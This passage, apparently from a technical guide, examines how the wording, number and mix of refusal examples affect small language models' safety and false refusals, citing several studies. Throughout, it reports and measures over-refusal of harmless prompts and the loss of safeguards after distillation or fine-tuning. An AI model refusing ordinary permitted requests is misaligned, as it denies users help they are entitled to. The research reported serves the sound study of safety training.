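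The model is then trained with reinforcement learning, where the reward is the response's helpfulness multiplied by its safety, each scored from 0 to 1. A harmful answer with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. Refusals with a safety score of 1 are rewarded according to their helpfulness, so a bare apology might get 0.1 and a refusal with a useful alternative might get 0.6.

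In a controlled comparison, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, against 87% for a refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The two models differed in both training examples and reward, so the results don't show how much the examples contributed. OpenAI also worked at frontier scale, with a setup like o4-mini's and then with GPT-5, so a developer who borrows the method would have to test whether a small model can learn where general guidance ends and dangerous detail begins.

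### How many responses to read

Suppose a pipeline has produced 2,000 responses, of which 40, or 2%, are wrong. A random sample of $n$ responses misses all the errors with a probability of about $0.98^n$. To find at least one with 95% probability, the developer needs

$$0.98^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3$$

so 149 responses are enough. The exact figure for a set of 2,000 is 143, because the reader never draws the same response twice, and 150 is a convenient target. In Zhang and colleagues' validation study, annotators took about 73 seconds to classify a response, which would make 150 responses about three hours' work. Checking them against a detailed policy will take longer.

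A clean sample doesn't prove that the set is clean. If the true error rate is 1%, a sample of 150 has about a one in five chance of containing no errors. A reader who notices only 70% of errors needs about 210 responses for the same assurance. These sample sizes also apply only to the set as a whole. If it has eight risk categories with 250 responses each, finding a 2% error rate within any one of them takes 112 responses from that category, or 896 in all. Starting with 150 and reading more wherever errors turn up takes less work.

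Four kinds of failure deserve particular attention.

Uniform phrasing is the easiest problem to find. Zhang and colleagues' instructions include an example closing line expressing hope that the response helps with the safe aspects of the question, and a model writing refusals will readily repeat it. A reader soon notices the repetition in a sample of the refusals, and can measure it across the whole set by counting how often each first and last sentence occurs, as with handwritten refusals.

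The teacher may also follow its own provider's policy instead of the developer's. Frontier models disagree a good deal about what to refuse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused only about 67% of the harmless FalseReject prompts that GPT-4.5 refused. To find this failure, the reader names the policy rule behind each response and marks the responses that match no rule. A random sample may contain few prompts on which the two policies differ, so the developer should add some. For the farming app, these would be ordinary questions about growing and selling khat.

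Sometimes the teacher model answers when the policy requires a refusal. A harm filter often misses this because the answer can be harmless. In an example that Zhang and colleagues give to their judge, a user asks how to bomb a concert, and the response offers advice on exits and emergency plans before pointing to crisis services. Zhang and colleagues score this response as safe, but a developer may want a plain refusal there. A reviewer should label each response as a refusal, a boundary response or an answer before checking what the policy required, because checking the policy first makes it easy to excuse a fluent response.

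To find refusals of harmless prompts, the developer needs to sample those prompts separately. If harmless prompts make up a tenth of the data, a random sample of 150 examples will contain about 15 of them, too few to reveal a modest rate of false refusal. A dataset made with IBM's recipe contains no harmless prompts by design, so the audit would find no false refusals, but the trained model might still refuse too much.

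### Cost and provider terms

Generating the text is cheap. If each call sends 1,600 tokens, mostly policy, and returns 200, and the provider charges $5 per million tokens sent and $25 per million returned, 2,000 responses cost $26. Strict filtering raises the cost. STAR-1 kept one of every 41 responses, and at that rate 2,000 kept responses would cost about $1,070 before scoring. Reasoning traces would add more. The policy and the audit are still likely to cost more in staff time than the generation does in fees.

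The provider's terms can be a bigger obstacle. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* give customers ownership of the outputs but forbid them to use the service to train competing AI models without approval. The May 2025 text of OpenAI's business agreement bars customers from using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI's products. It makes exceptions for classifiers kept in-house and for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models, but neither covers a small chat model shipped in an app. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks such documents, recorded a version of the agreement updated on December 1, 2025, and OpenAI's *Service terms* of November 13, 2026 still refer to it. OpenAI's terms for individuals, which took effect in January 2026, contain the same ban. They also forbid presenting output, including model-written refusals, as human-written.

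Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) also forbid developing models that compete with its services, and ConductAtlas lists competitive model development among the prohibited uses in the 2026 terms. These clauses don't specify how similar two products must be to compete. Whether a 3-billion-parameter farming assistant competes with Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini is a question to settle with the provider in writing before generating any data.

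A developer can avoid the question by choosing a teacher model whose licence allows this use. NVIDIA's *How to Build License-Compliant Synthetic Data Pipelines for AI Model Distillation* (2026) recommends hosted models that the hosting service lists as eligible for distillation, which here means training one model on another's output. NVIDIA is promoting its own model and tools there, so the developer should still read the licence. Ready-made datasets also come with conditions. Wang and colleagues released STAR-1 for non-commercial research only, so a developer can't use it for a commercial app.

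## How the wording, number and mix of examples change the result

People and frontier models can both write good or poor refusals. When researchers kept the type of author fixed and changed only the refusals' wording, their number, or the other examples mixed in with them, the resulting models sometimes differed by 20 percentage points or more. A comparison of human and model authors that ignores these properties can easily mistake an effect of wording for an effect of authorship.

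### The refusal statement and the rationale

A typical refusal consists of a stock sentence that declines (the refusal statement) and an explanation (the rationale). In *Refuse without Refusal*, Minji Kim and Hyounghun Kim tested what each part contributes. They took 256 of the safety examples that Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues had generated with GPT-3.5-turbo for *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023). They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to rearrange each refusal into several versions, keeping the original wording where possible. They then mixed each version with the same 1,024 ordinary instructions and answers, and fine-tuned four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on each mixture.

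The table shows the share of prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered after training on each version. The sample responses are invented replies to the farming app's question about smuggling khat. The table includes only the harmless prompts from XSTest, so a higher share is better there. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain plainly harmful requests, so a lower share is better.

| Version | Sample response | XSTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
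|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | I can't help with that. Smuggling khat is illegal in many countries. People who try it can go to prison. | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Statement in the middle | Smuggling khat is illegal in many countries. I can't help with that. People who try it can go to prison. | 58% | 3% | 3% |
| Statement at the end | Smuggling khat is illegal in many countries. People who try it can go to prison. I can't help with that. | 60% | 2% | 4% |
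| Statement only | I can't help with that. | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Rationale only | Smuggling khat is illegal in many countries. People who try it can go to prison. | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Generic rationale | This kind of activity is illegal in many countries. People who try it can go to prison. | 66% | 3% | 2% |
| Request-specific rationale | Smuggling khat across borders is illegal in many countries. People who smuggle khat can go to prison. | 80% | 4% | 5% |

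Removing the statement raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered from 39% to 71%. Harmful answers stayed at 2% on AdvBench but rose from 2% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 requests. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the MaliciousInstruct figures were 0% and 2%. The other three models gained 24 to 28 points on XSTest. Two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B, gained 19 and 25 points, but each also answered five more of the MaliciousInstruct requests. The change may therefore make the smallest models somewhat less safe. Every version did worse on harder sets of harmful prompts.

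When tested with a question about how to blow up a balloon, the Llama model trained on full refusals apologized and declined to give any information that could cause harm, while the one trained on rationales alone gave instructions.

The rationales' greater length doesn't explain the difference. The statements averaged 89 characters and the rationales 361, so Kim and Kim also tested rationales cut to their first sentence, which averaged about 98 characters. The Llama model trained on these short rationales answered 74% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 48% for the model trained on statements alone.

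Rationales worked better when they named the requested action. For a request about making counterfeit money, the specific version calls counterfeiting illegal, while the generic one refers only to "this kind of behavior". After training on specific rationales, the four models answered 12 to 14 points more of the prompts in XSTest and 1 to 5 points more of those in MaliciousInstruct than after training on generic ones.

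If a refusal contains only a rationale, the user never gets a plain statement that the app won't help. A developer who wants to include that statement can put it at the end, where it did less damage than at the beginning in all four models.

The size of these effects depends partly on the scoring. For harmless prompts, the judge counted any response with an apology or a warning as a refusal, so a model that has learned to open with an apology loses points even when it goes on to give useful advice. The experiment also started from base models. Meta's chat version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 85% of the XSTest prompts, along with 7% of AdvBench and 4% of MaliciousInstruct. A developer who starts from such a model has less room for improvement, and the experiment doesn't show how much badly worded refusals would harm it.

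### Four ways of writing the same rules

Tone can matter too. Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Creed*, compared four training sets based on the same twelve safety rules, which cover subjects such as weapons, fraud and privacy. A teacher model received the rules as standing instructions and responded to a shared pool of requests. Each set had 130 examples, of which 100 were refusals. What varied was mainly how the teacher's instructions expressed the rules:

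- **Plain rules:** a numbered list of prohibitions. To a user with heart problems who asks whether to drink 10 or 15 energy drinks a day, the response advises against it, explains the strain on the heart and suggests a doctor.
- **Creed:** the same rules as the commandments of an invented faith. The response declines and cites the commandments.
- **Creed with identity examples:** the same instructions as the creed, but 20 of the 30 harmless examples give way to ones in which the assistant describes its own nature and beliefs.
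- **Professional commitments:** first-person promises, each with a short reason. The response bluntly calls the combination dangerous and suggests raising the tiredness with a doctor.

Zhang fine-tuned three small chat models with LoRA and tested them on 320 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Two LLM judges labelled the responses, and manual review settled disagreements and borderline cases. The table shows the share of requests that each model refused.

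| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 59.4% | 50.9% |
| Plain rules | 64.1% | 61.3% | 52.8% |
| Creed | 67.8% | 62.8% | 57.5% |
| Creed with identity examples | 63.7% | 63.4% | 54.1% |
| Professional commitments | 74.4% | 74.1% | 76.9% |

The professional version beat the plain-rules version by 10 to 24 points, although a model wrote both from the same rules. A gap of that size between human-written and model-written refusals may therefore reflect how they are worded rather than who wrote them.

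It is less clear which feature of the professional version helped. Zhang wrote it to test whether religious and identity language was necessary, but its responses also tended to be shorter and more direct. The gains also came from different types of request in the two models. In Qwen, the professional version produced 47 more refusals than the untrained model, 34 of them refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. In Llama, most of the gain came from requests that supply background material, where the refusal rate rose from 46.9% to 85.2%.

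The models may also have become too cautious. Zhang argues that they didn't, because scores on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and ARC-Challenge, barely differed between the versions. But those tests aren't designed to provoke false refusals, and Zhang ran no test with harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The results show that wording can change the block rate a great deal, but not that the professional version is better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

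### How training ties refusal to surface words

Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless, and the training loss doesn't indicate which words make the request harmful. If the harmless wording never appears with a helpful answer in the training data, the model can learn to refuse any request that contains it.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They define a refusal trigger as what remains of a harmful training request after the harmful intent is removed. For example, one training request was for instructions on breaking into a locked filing cabinet and stealing documents from an office. GPT-4o turned it into a request to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". It then wrote three further versions, each less similar to the original.

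The researchers fine-tuned models with a weighted loss:

$$L = \alpha \sum_{i} \ell(x^{h}_i, y^{r}_i) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{j} \ell(x^{b}_j, y^{a}_j)$$

The first sum covers harmful requests $x^h$ with refusals $y^r$, the second covers harmless requests $x^b$ with helpful answers $y^a$, and $\ell$ is the loss on one pair. At $\alpha = 1$ the model trains on refusals alone. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the helpful answers have four times the weight of the refusals. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model declined the harmless requests. The model had previously been altered to remove its refusals.

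| Harmless request | Before training | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger: access the cabinet legally and securely | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Close paraphrase | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail removed | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Loosely related: obtain documents safely from an office | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

When trained only on refusals, the model refused almost everything. When the training data also included helpful answers, false refusals became less common as the wording of prompts grew less similar to the training requests, but the model still refused even loosely related prompts almost half the time.

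Kim and Kim found a similar connection for single words. They trained on rationales alone but added a refusal statement to the roughly 51 responses whose requests contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless prompts containing it that the Llama model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while the share for "drug" stayed at 80%. The result for "money" is less clear because the share fell from 60% to 36% when the statement accompanied that word, but also fell to 42% when it accompanied any of the other four. Each percentage is based on only 50 prompts.

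A fixed opening can cause the same problem even if it doesn't decline anything. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, the share of XSTest prompts that the Llama model answered fell from 71% to 44%. This is probably because a model chooses each token based on the ones before it. In the safety data, a warning always followed this opening, so a model that begins an answer with it tends to continue with a warning. Asked how to fix a cracked pipe, the model trained with the opening thanked the user, described the dangers of plumbing and recommended a professional, while the model trained on plain rationales explained how to use epoxy putty.

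Varying the refusal statement helped only partly. With 15 different statements in place of the usual ones, the Llama model answered 55% of XSTest, up from 39%. Gemma-2-9B stayed at 44%. Mistral-7B improved from 49% to 63% but also answered 10% of AdvBench, up from 1%. A team that asks its writers, human or model, to vary their refusal statements should therefore measure the block rate again.

### Adding matched harmless examples

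Xue and colleagues' remedy is to train on the triggers, each paired with a helpful answer. They compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 general ones from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. The table shows results for the same Llama 3 model on Koala, which contains ordinary conversational requests, and HEx-PHI, which contains harmful ones.

| Test | Before training | Refusals + 22,000 general examples | Refusals + 248 matched examples |
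|---|---|---|---|
| Koala, refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| GSM8K mathematics, refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| OR-Bench hard set, refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful requests answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| HEx-PHI, harmful requests answered | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

The matched examples prevented many false refusals with little loss of safety. The paper's text describes the refusal rate as falling below its starting level, but in the results for this model, it did not do so on any harmless test.

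The general examples also did suspiciously badly. The model trained with them refused 96% of school mathematics problems, yet Bianchi and colleagues mixed as many as 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 Alpaca examples without making their models refuse nearly so often. The weighting of the loss may explain the difference. Xue and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for set phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which misses refusals worded differently.

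Their more convincing evidence comes from varying how closely the harmless examples match. Refusals on Koala rose from 21.1% with close matches to 54.6% with triggers that had one detail removed and 60.3% with loosely related ones. Harmful answers on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to 3.5% and 4.2%, respectively. Close matches therefore reduce false refusals most but seem to lower the block rate by a few points, as the harmless rewrites in STAR-1 did. FalseReject, with harder look-alikes, avoided most of that drop.

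For the farming app, each smuggling request should be paired with a legitimate question, such as "Which permits do I need to take khat across the border?", and a real answer. Both human writers and frontier models can write these examples along with the refusals. If only one of them does, a difference in results may come from the added examples rather than from who wrote the refusals.

### How many refusals to add

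The best-known experiment on the number of safety examples dates from 2023, and its models are long out of date. Bianchi and colleagues added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general ones and fine-tuned LLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters and a Falcon model of 7 billion. A model wrote the safety responses, most of which were refusals, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

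Without safety examples, 44 of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's first 50 responses to malicious instructions were unsafe. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000 (about 2% to 5% of the training data). Scores on three general benchmarks changed by less than a point. But with 2,000 safety examples, the model was overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts.

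*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed curve, using the same safety data with Llama 2 7B. A small model trained on human ratings assigns the harm score, which runs from 0 to 4. The last column shows the share of disguised attacks in another benchmark, SALAD-Bench, that drew an unsafe response. Both columns are for randomly chosen safety examples.

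| Safety examples added to 20,000 | Harm score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | about 58% |
| 50 | 2.16 | 50.7% |
| 100 | 1.84 | 38.7% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 27.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 14.4% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 7.1% |

The first 250 examples accounted for almost four-fifths of the total reduction in the harm score. The last 500 made little difference to safety, and Pham and colleagues found that false refusals increased as the sets grew.

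The wording affects how fast they increase. Kim and Kim repeated their experiment with larger safety sets. The table shows the share of harmless XSTest prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered.

| Safety examples | Statement only | Statement, then rationale | Rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 39% | 71% |
| 512 | 32% | 37% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 36% | 71% |
| 2,048 | 16% | 35% | 70% |

With statements alone, eight times as much data cut the model's answers to harmless prompts by two-thirds. With rationales alone, adding examples barely changed its XSTest result, while harmful answers on MaliciousInstruct fell from 6% to 0%. The other models' XSTest results fell more with rationales alone, from 65% to 54% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 68% to 60% for Gemma-2-9B. The number of examples that works for one model may not work for another, so developers should test several sizes on their own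 model.

### Which examples to choose

A small set of examples is easier to select carefully. Pham and colleagues used a classifier to sort the safety data into four types, by whether the request was harmful and whether the response refused it. They then added 50 examples of one type at a time and found that refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most.

The sorting also revealed mistakes that manual reviewers had missed. In one example, the response to a harmless request for research on Kentucky's robbery laws is only a warning that robbery is illegal. Training on it teaches the model to refuse harmless requests.

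The researchers next combined this filter with methods for covering different kinds of harm. One method draws equal numbers of refusals from each harm category. Another compares every refusal with labelled examples from BeaverTails, a large public safety dataset, and takes the closest matches for each category.

The abstract reports a reduction in harmfulness of up to 41%, which matches the result for 100 refusals chosen by similarity. They lowered the harm score from 2.37 to 1.39. Choosing 100 at random lowered it to 1.84, or by 22%, so selecting by similarity accounts for a little under half of the 41% reduction. The abstract also gives the added data as 0.05%, and the conference version, *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget* (2025), repeats that figure. But 100 examples added to 20,000 is 0.5%. Adding 0.05% would mean adding ten examples, fewer than the 50 in the smallest set tested.

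The 41% probably also reflects some luck. The similarity method had only one run at each size, and its harm score was slightly worse with 150 examples (1.44) than with 100. It also chose examples close to BeaverTails, which supplied the test prompts for the harm score. But the method helped on SALAD-Bench too, where the same 100 examples brought attack success down to 24.8%, compared with 38.7% for randomly chosen examples.

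The results for the balanced method are more reliable because they are averaged over several runs. It lowered the harm score by 33% with 100 examples and by 50% with 150. With 500 examples, it scored 0.61 and random selection scored 0.64, a difference within the margin of error. Across four other models with 100 examples each, balanced selection beat random selection by 3% to 16%. Selection seems worth the effort for one or two hundred refusals and matters much less for 500.

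Bianchi and colleagues compared training on questions, such as how to break into a house, with training on instructions, such as to write a guide to breaking in. Models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on instructions or on an even mix. People and models may write questions and instructions in different proportions, and that alone could explain a difference in results between their datasets.

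### What to check before crediting the author

If a small model trained on human-written refusals has a better block rate than one trained on model-written refusals, the developer should compare the two datasets on six properties before concluding that people write better refusals.

| Property | What to record | How to equalise it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Average and spread of tokens per response, separately for statement and rationale | Give both authors the same minimum and maximum |
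| Opening phrase | Share of responses with each of the ten commonest openings, and where the refusal statement stands | Fix the position of the statement, and use the same list of openings in the same proportions |
| Specificity | Share of rationales that name the requested action, from a hand-labelled sample | Require every rationale to name it |
| Number | Distinct requests, distinct responses and passes through the data, as well as the size of the general dataset | Train on equal numbers with identical general data |
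| Topic coverage | Examples in each risk category, and the split between questions and instructions | Have both authors respond to the same requests |
| Harmless look-alikes | Their share of the data, and how closely each matches a harmful request | Use the same look-alikes with the same answers in both sets |

It is best to equalise the human-written and model-written refusals through the instructions that the person and the model receive before writing. If a language model later rewrites the human refusals to match the others, as the Llama model did with the 256 examples in Kim and Kim's experiment, the human set becomes partly model-written. When two finished datasets can't be made equal, the developer should publish the measured differences with the result, for example that 90% of the refusals in one set open with the same apology, compared with 10% in the other.

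## Why a stronger model's refusals can fail in a small model

A small model can become less safe after training on a frontier model's refusals, even when those refusals follow the policy and pass every filter. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the clearest case in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They suggest three causes: the content of the teacher's responses, weaknesses of the teacher that grow in the student, and forgetting. They tested only the first directly, and that test has gaps.

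### The o1-mini experiment

The researchers wanted three small chat models to refuse harmful requests in many languages. They had OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, respond to 28,190 prompts in ten languages from XSafety, a public safety dataset. Then they fine-tuned the small models on the prompts and responses with LoRA for two epochs. They tested the models on MultiJail, which has 3,150 prompts in ten languages, six of them absent from XSafety. On MultiJail, o1-mini itself gave unsafe responses to only 3.1% of prompts, so it looked like a good teacher.

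GPT-4o labelled each response as safe, unsafe or invalid, where invalid means irrelevant or not a natural sentence. The attack success rate is the share labelled unsafe. The last column of the table shows results after a second round of training on only the plainest refusals.

| Model | Before training | All o1-mini responses | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 11.96% |
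| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.03% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |

Training on everything o1-mini wrote made Gemma unsafe on more than 500 additional prompts. Gemma and Qwen still became less safe when the researchers repeated the training, with unsafe rates averaging 19.7% and 8.6% over five runs. Llama's unsafe rate rose in only one of four runs and ended between 11.7% and 12.0% in the other three, slightly below the starting rate. (The paper reports a mean of 12.73% for the four runs, but they average 12.37%.) Llama didn't get safer in those three runs, because its share of safe responses fell from 77.3% to about 71% as more of its output became invalid.

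Some of Qwen's apparent loss of safety comes from a gain in fluency. Before training, 87% of its Swahili responses were invalid. Training cut that share by about ten percentage points, and unsafe responses rose correspondingly. But the attack success rate also rose in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, from 2.7% to 4.4%.

Neither LoRA nor small size seems to be the cause. Full fine-tuning left Gemma at 19.8%, and three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters also got worse, with Llama 2 13B going from 3.2% to 11.6%. All three small models lost 5 to 8 points on the GSM8K mathematics test, and training on simple refusals alone did not prevent this loss.

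### Are boundary responses to blame?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues used Gemma-3-12B to classify o1-mini's responses. It labelled 57.2% as simple refusals, 33.1% as boundary responses and 9.7% as neither. When a user asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, for example, o1-mini discussed motorways and unemployment and explained why they can't be separated from genocide. The Gemma model trained on such data answered the same question by listing ideas that had appealed to Germans at the time, including antisemitism.

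A boundary response to the farming app's question about smuggling khat might read: "Khat smuggling exists because the fresh leaves sell for far more abroad, and customs services have stepped up their checks. Anyone caught can face prison." This invented reply contains nothing dangerous, but it begins like an answer to the question.

The opening of a response matters a good deal. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared the next-token probabilities of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without a safety instruction, on 500 harmful requests. The probabilities differed most within the first 10 tokens, and the difference faded after about 30. A strong teacher can start discussing a dangerous subject and stop in time, but a small model trained on its refusals may learn to start the same way without learning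 where to stop.

The results for simple refusals seem to support this, since Llama and Qwen were safer than before any training. But Gemma still gave more than twice as many unsafe responses as the untrained model, so boundary responses can't be the whole explanation, even if the test is sound.

The test also changed several things at once. Keeping only simple refusals cut the training set from 28,190 examples to 16,115, and the researchers did not train on a random 16,115 for comparison. The filter also removed the "neither" group, which could include responses that complied with harmful requests. The sorting instructions counted lists, bullet points and mathematics questions as signs of a boundary response, because earlier work had linked them to weaker safeguards. Some of the 33.1% may therefore have been labelled boundary responses only because of their format.

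Some source prompts may not call for refusal. The question about Hitler asks for an opinion on history, and under many policies a model should answer it. If the filter removed mainly prompts that o1-mini had answered for good reason, the remaining data would teach the student to refuse whenever a subject is sensitive. That would lower attack success but also cause false refusals, which the researchers did not measure.

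*FalseReject*, described earlier, provides contrary evidence, because many of its responses are boundary responses and the small models trained on them stayed about as safe. But its prompts were harmless, so discussing the subject was appropriate. The models were also base models, and most of their training data was general. The damage may come from pairing a boundary response with a request that should be plainly refused.

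A better test would keep all the prompts and rewrite the 9,341 boundary responses as refusals where the policy requires them and as direct answers elsewhere. The experiment also didn't train a model on human-written responses, so it doesn't show that human refusals would have worked better. The same kind of careful discussion might have done the same damage if a person had written it.

### Damage from harmless training data

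Further training of almost any kind can weaken a chat model's trained refusals. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) took three small chat models whose developers had already trained them to refuse, and trained them further on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions with human-written answers. In some runs they also trained the small model to match the token probabilities of a larger model from the same family. They varied whether the training text included the chat template, the special markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's.

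The table shows attack success on SORRY-Bench for Gemma-2-2B, which was also the most affected student in the o1-mini experiment. The untrained model scored 16.0%.

| Training | Without chat template | With chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers only | 28.7% | 53.2% |
| Human-written answers and a larger Gemma teacher | 19.2% | 51.4% |

Training on harmless answers written by people more than tripled attack success, with or without a teacher model. With the chat template, the 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen students lost only 2 to 5 points on the same test. Gemma-2-2B may lose its safeguards easily, which would explain much of its result with o1-mini regardless of what the responses contained. Dropping the template reduces the damage, but on another benchmark, HarmBench, the Llama student taught by a larger model still went from 12.2% to 29.8% without the template.

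To tell whether a small model became less safe because of forgetting or because of bad refusals, a developer needs to train another copy for equally long on harmless data alone. If that copy loses as much safety as the one trained on the teacher's refusals, rewriting the refusals won't help much.

### How well the text fits the student

Text can also suit one student better than another. The loss that a model gives a response before training measures this. Suppose a refusal has 20 tokens, and the student gives them an average probability of 0.5 (the geometric mean). With natural logarithms, which give a loss in nats, the total is

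$$-20 \ln 0.5 \approx 13.9$$

At an average probability of 0.1, the loss over 20 tokens is $-20 \ln 0.1 \approx 46.1$ nats. Researchers often report perplexity, which is $e^{L/T}$ for a loss $L$ over $T$ tokens. Perplexity is 2 at an average probability of 0.5 and 10 at 0.1, as if the student were choosing among 2 or 10 equally likely tokens at each step.

Unlikely text also produces larger training updates. The update to a target token's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability, so it is 1.8 times as large for a token with a probability of 0.1 as for one with a probability of 0.5. The larger update is useful if the token is unlikely because the student would have complied with the request, but if the token is unlikely only because the author's style is unfamiliar, the update changes the model for no benefit and may disturb other abilities.

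The idea became prominent in 2024 through work on reasoning tasks. In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) fine-tuned two models on up to 1,000 questions per task, answered by people, by GPT-4 or by Claude 3.5. The model-written answers were much more predictable to both models than the human ones. Mistral-7B solved 20.6% of algebra test problems after training on human algebra answers and 30.2% after training on GPT-4's. Its score on GSM8K, which it hadn't trained on, fell from 41.3% to 26.4% with the human answers and rose to 55.3% with GPT-4's.

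More detailed explanations did not explain the difference. When GPT-4 expanded the human solutions step by step in their original style, the results were usually worse than when it wrote solutions in its own style. But the gains were much smaller for Llama-2-13B, and occasionally negative. A strong model also reliably finds the right answer to a math problem, whereas the right refusal depends on a policy.

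Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, compare human and synthetic text, including on safety. They used Dolly's human-written answers and had models write new answers to the same questions. Llama-3.1-8B's median perplexity was 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on those of other small models and 7.04 on the human ones. For a 20-token response, these are losses of about 6, 19 and 39 nats.

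If the same gap holds for refusals, hand-curated refusals will be the hardest for a small model to learn. The gap may well be narrower, though, because refusals use many stock phrases, while the Dolly answers range from facts to creative writing.

Training data that fit the model well did not protect its safeguards. The researchers trained one version of the 8-billion-parameter model on the human answers, one on its own answers and one on answers from several small models. They then tested these three versions and the original on harmful requests combined with jailbreak instructions, and a larger Llama model rated each response for harm and quality. Fine-tuning on either human or synthetic answers could weaken the model's refusals. The version trained on human answers often produced harmful text of poor quality. The version trained on its own answers produced 36.3% of the responses that were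 both harmful and well written, compared with the 25% expected if all four models had produced equal shares.

The study shows that low perplexity doesn't guarantee safety, but not whether people or models write better refusals, because its training data was all general and not meant to teach refusal. Its ratings also came from a single automatic judge, and longer model-written answers may have taught a style that the judge scored highly.

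### Letting the student write its own refusals

If unfamiliar wording is the problem, the student can reword the refusals itself. *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) treats ordinary fine-tuning as an attempt to close the gap between the model's own output and the dataset. In its method, the student first rewords each reference answer and is then trained on the reworded version. For the farming app, the student would receive the khat question with the approved refusal and restate that refusal in its own words. A reviewer would still have to check that the restatement kept the rule and the offer of lawful help.

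Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) object in *ThinkSafe* that this needs a safe reference for every harmful request. A developer with a set of gold refusals already has these references, but the *ThinkSafe* method works without them. The researchers tell the student that the next prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, record its response, and discard the response if Llama Guard finds it unsafe. They leave the instruction out of the training pair. For harmless prompts, the student responds as usual.

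They also express fit as a formula. Let $p$ be the student's distribution of responses to a request, $\alpha$ the share of those responses that a safety filter accepts, and $p^{+}$ the student's distribution over accepted responses only. For any author whose responses $r$ all pass the filter,

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = -\ln \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^{+})$$

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term is the unavoidable divergence from giving up unsafe responses. If the filter accepts a fifth of what the student writes, this term is 1.6 nats. The second term is the additional divergence from another author's wording and choices. It is zero only if that author responds exactly as the student does when the student's response is safe. The formula applies to both human authors and teacher models. It measures how far the targets are from what the student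 usually writes, but it doesn't measure how safe the student will be after training.

The table shows the share of HarmBench requests that drew a harmful response. SafeChain and STAR-1 are the teacher-written datasets described earlier. SafeChain used the same pool of prompts as the self-generated data.

| Model | Before training | SafeChain | STAR-1 | Self-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.4% | 58.6% | 56.6% | 40.4% |
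| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.7% | 47.3% | 37.4% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.2% | 43.7% | 33.7% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% | 41.2% | 24.4% | 9.1% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 52.3% | 44.5% | 21.3% | 27.1% |

Self-generated refusals worked best on all four Qwen models, and training on SafeChain made the two larger ones less safe. Fu and colleagues found the same with full fine-tuning. Training on SafeChain raised Qwen3-8B's average harm rate on three benchmarks from 27.3% to 34.0%, while training on self-generated data cut it to 1.1%. (The two papers name different DeepSeek models as SafeChain's teacher.) STAR-1 did better than self-generated data on R1-Distill-8B, but the model then refused 12.0% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 1.6% after training on its own refusals.

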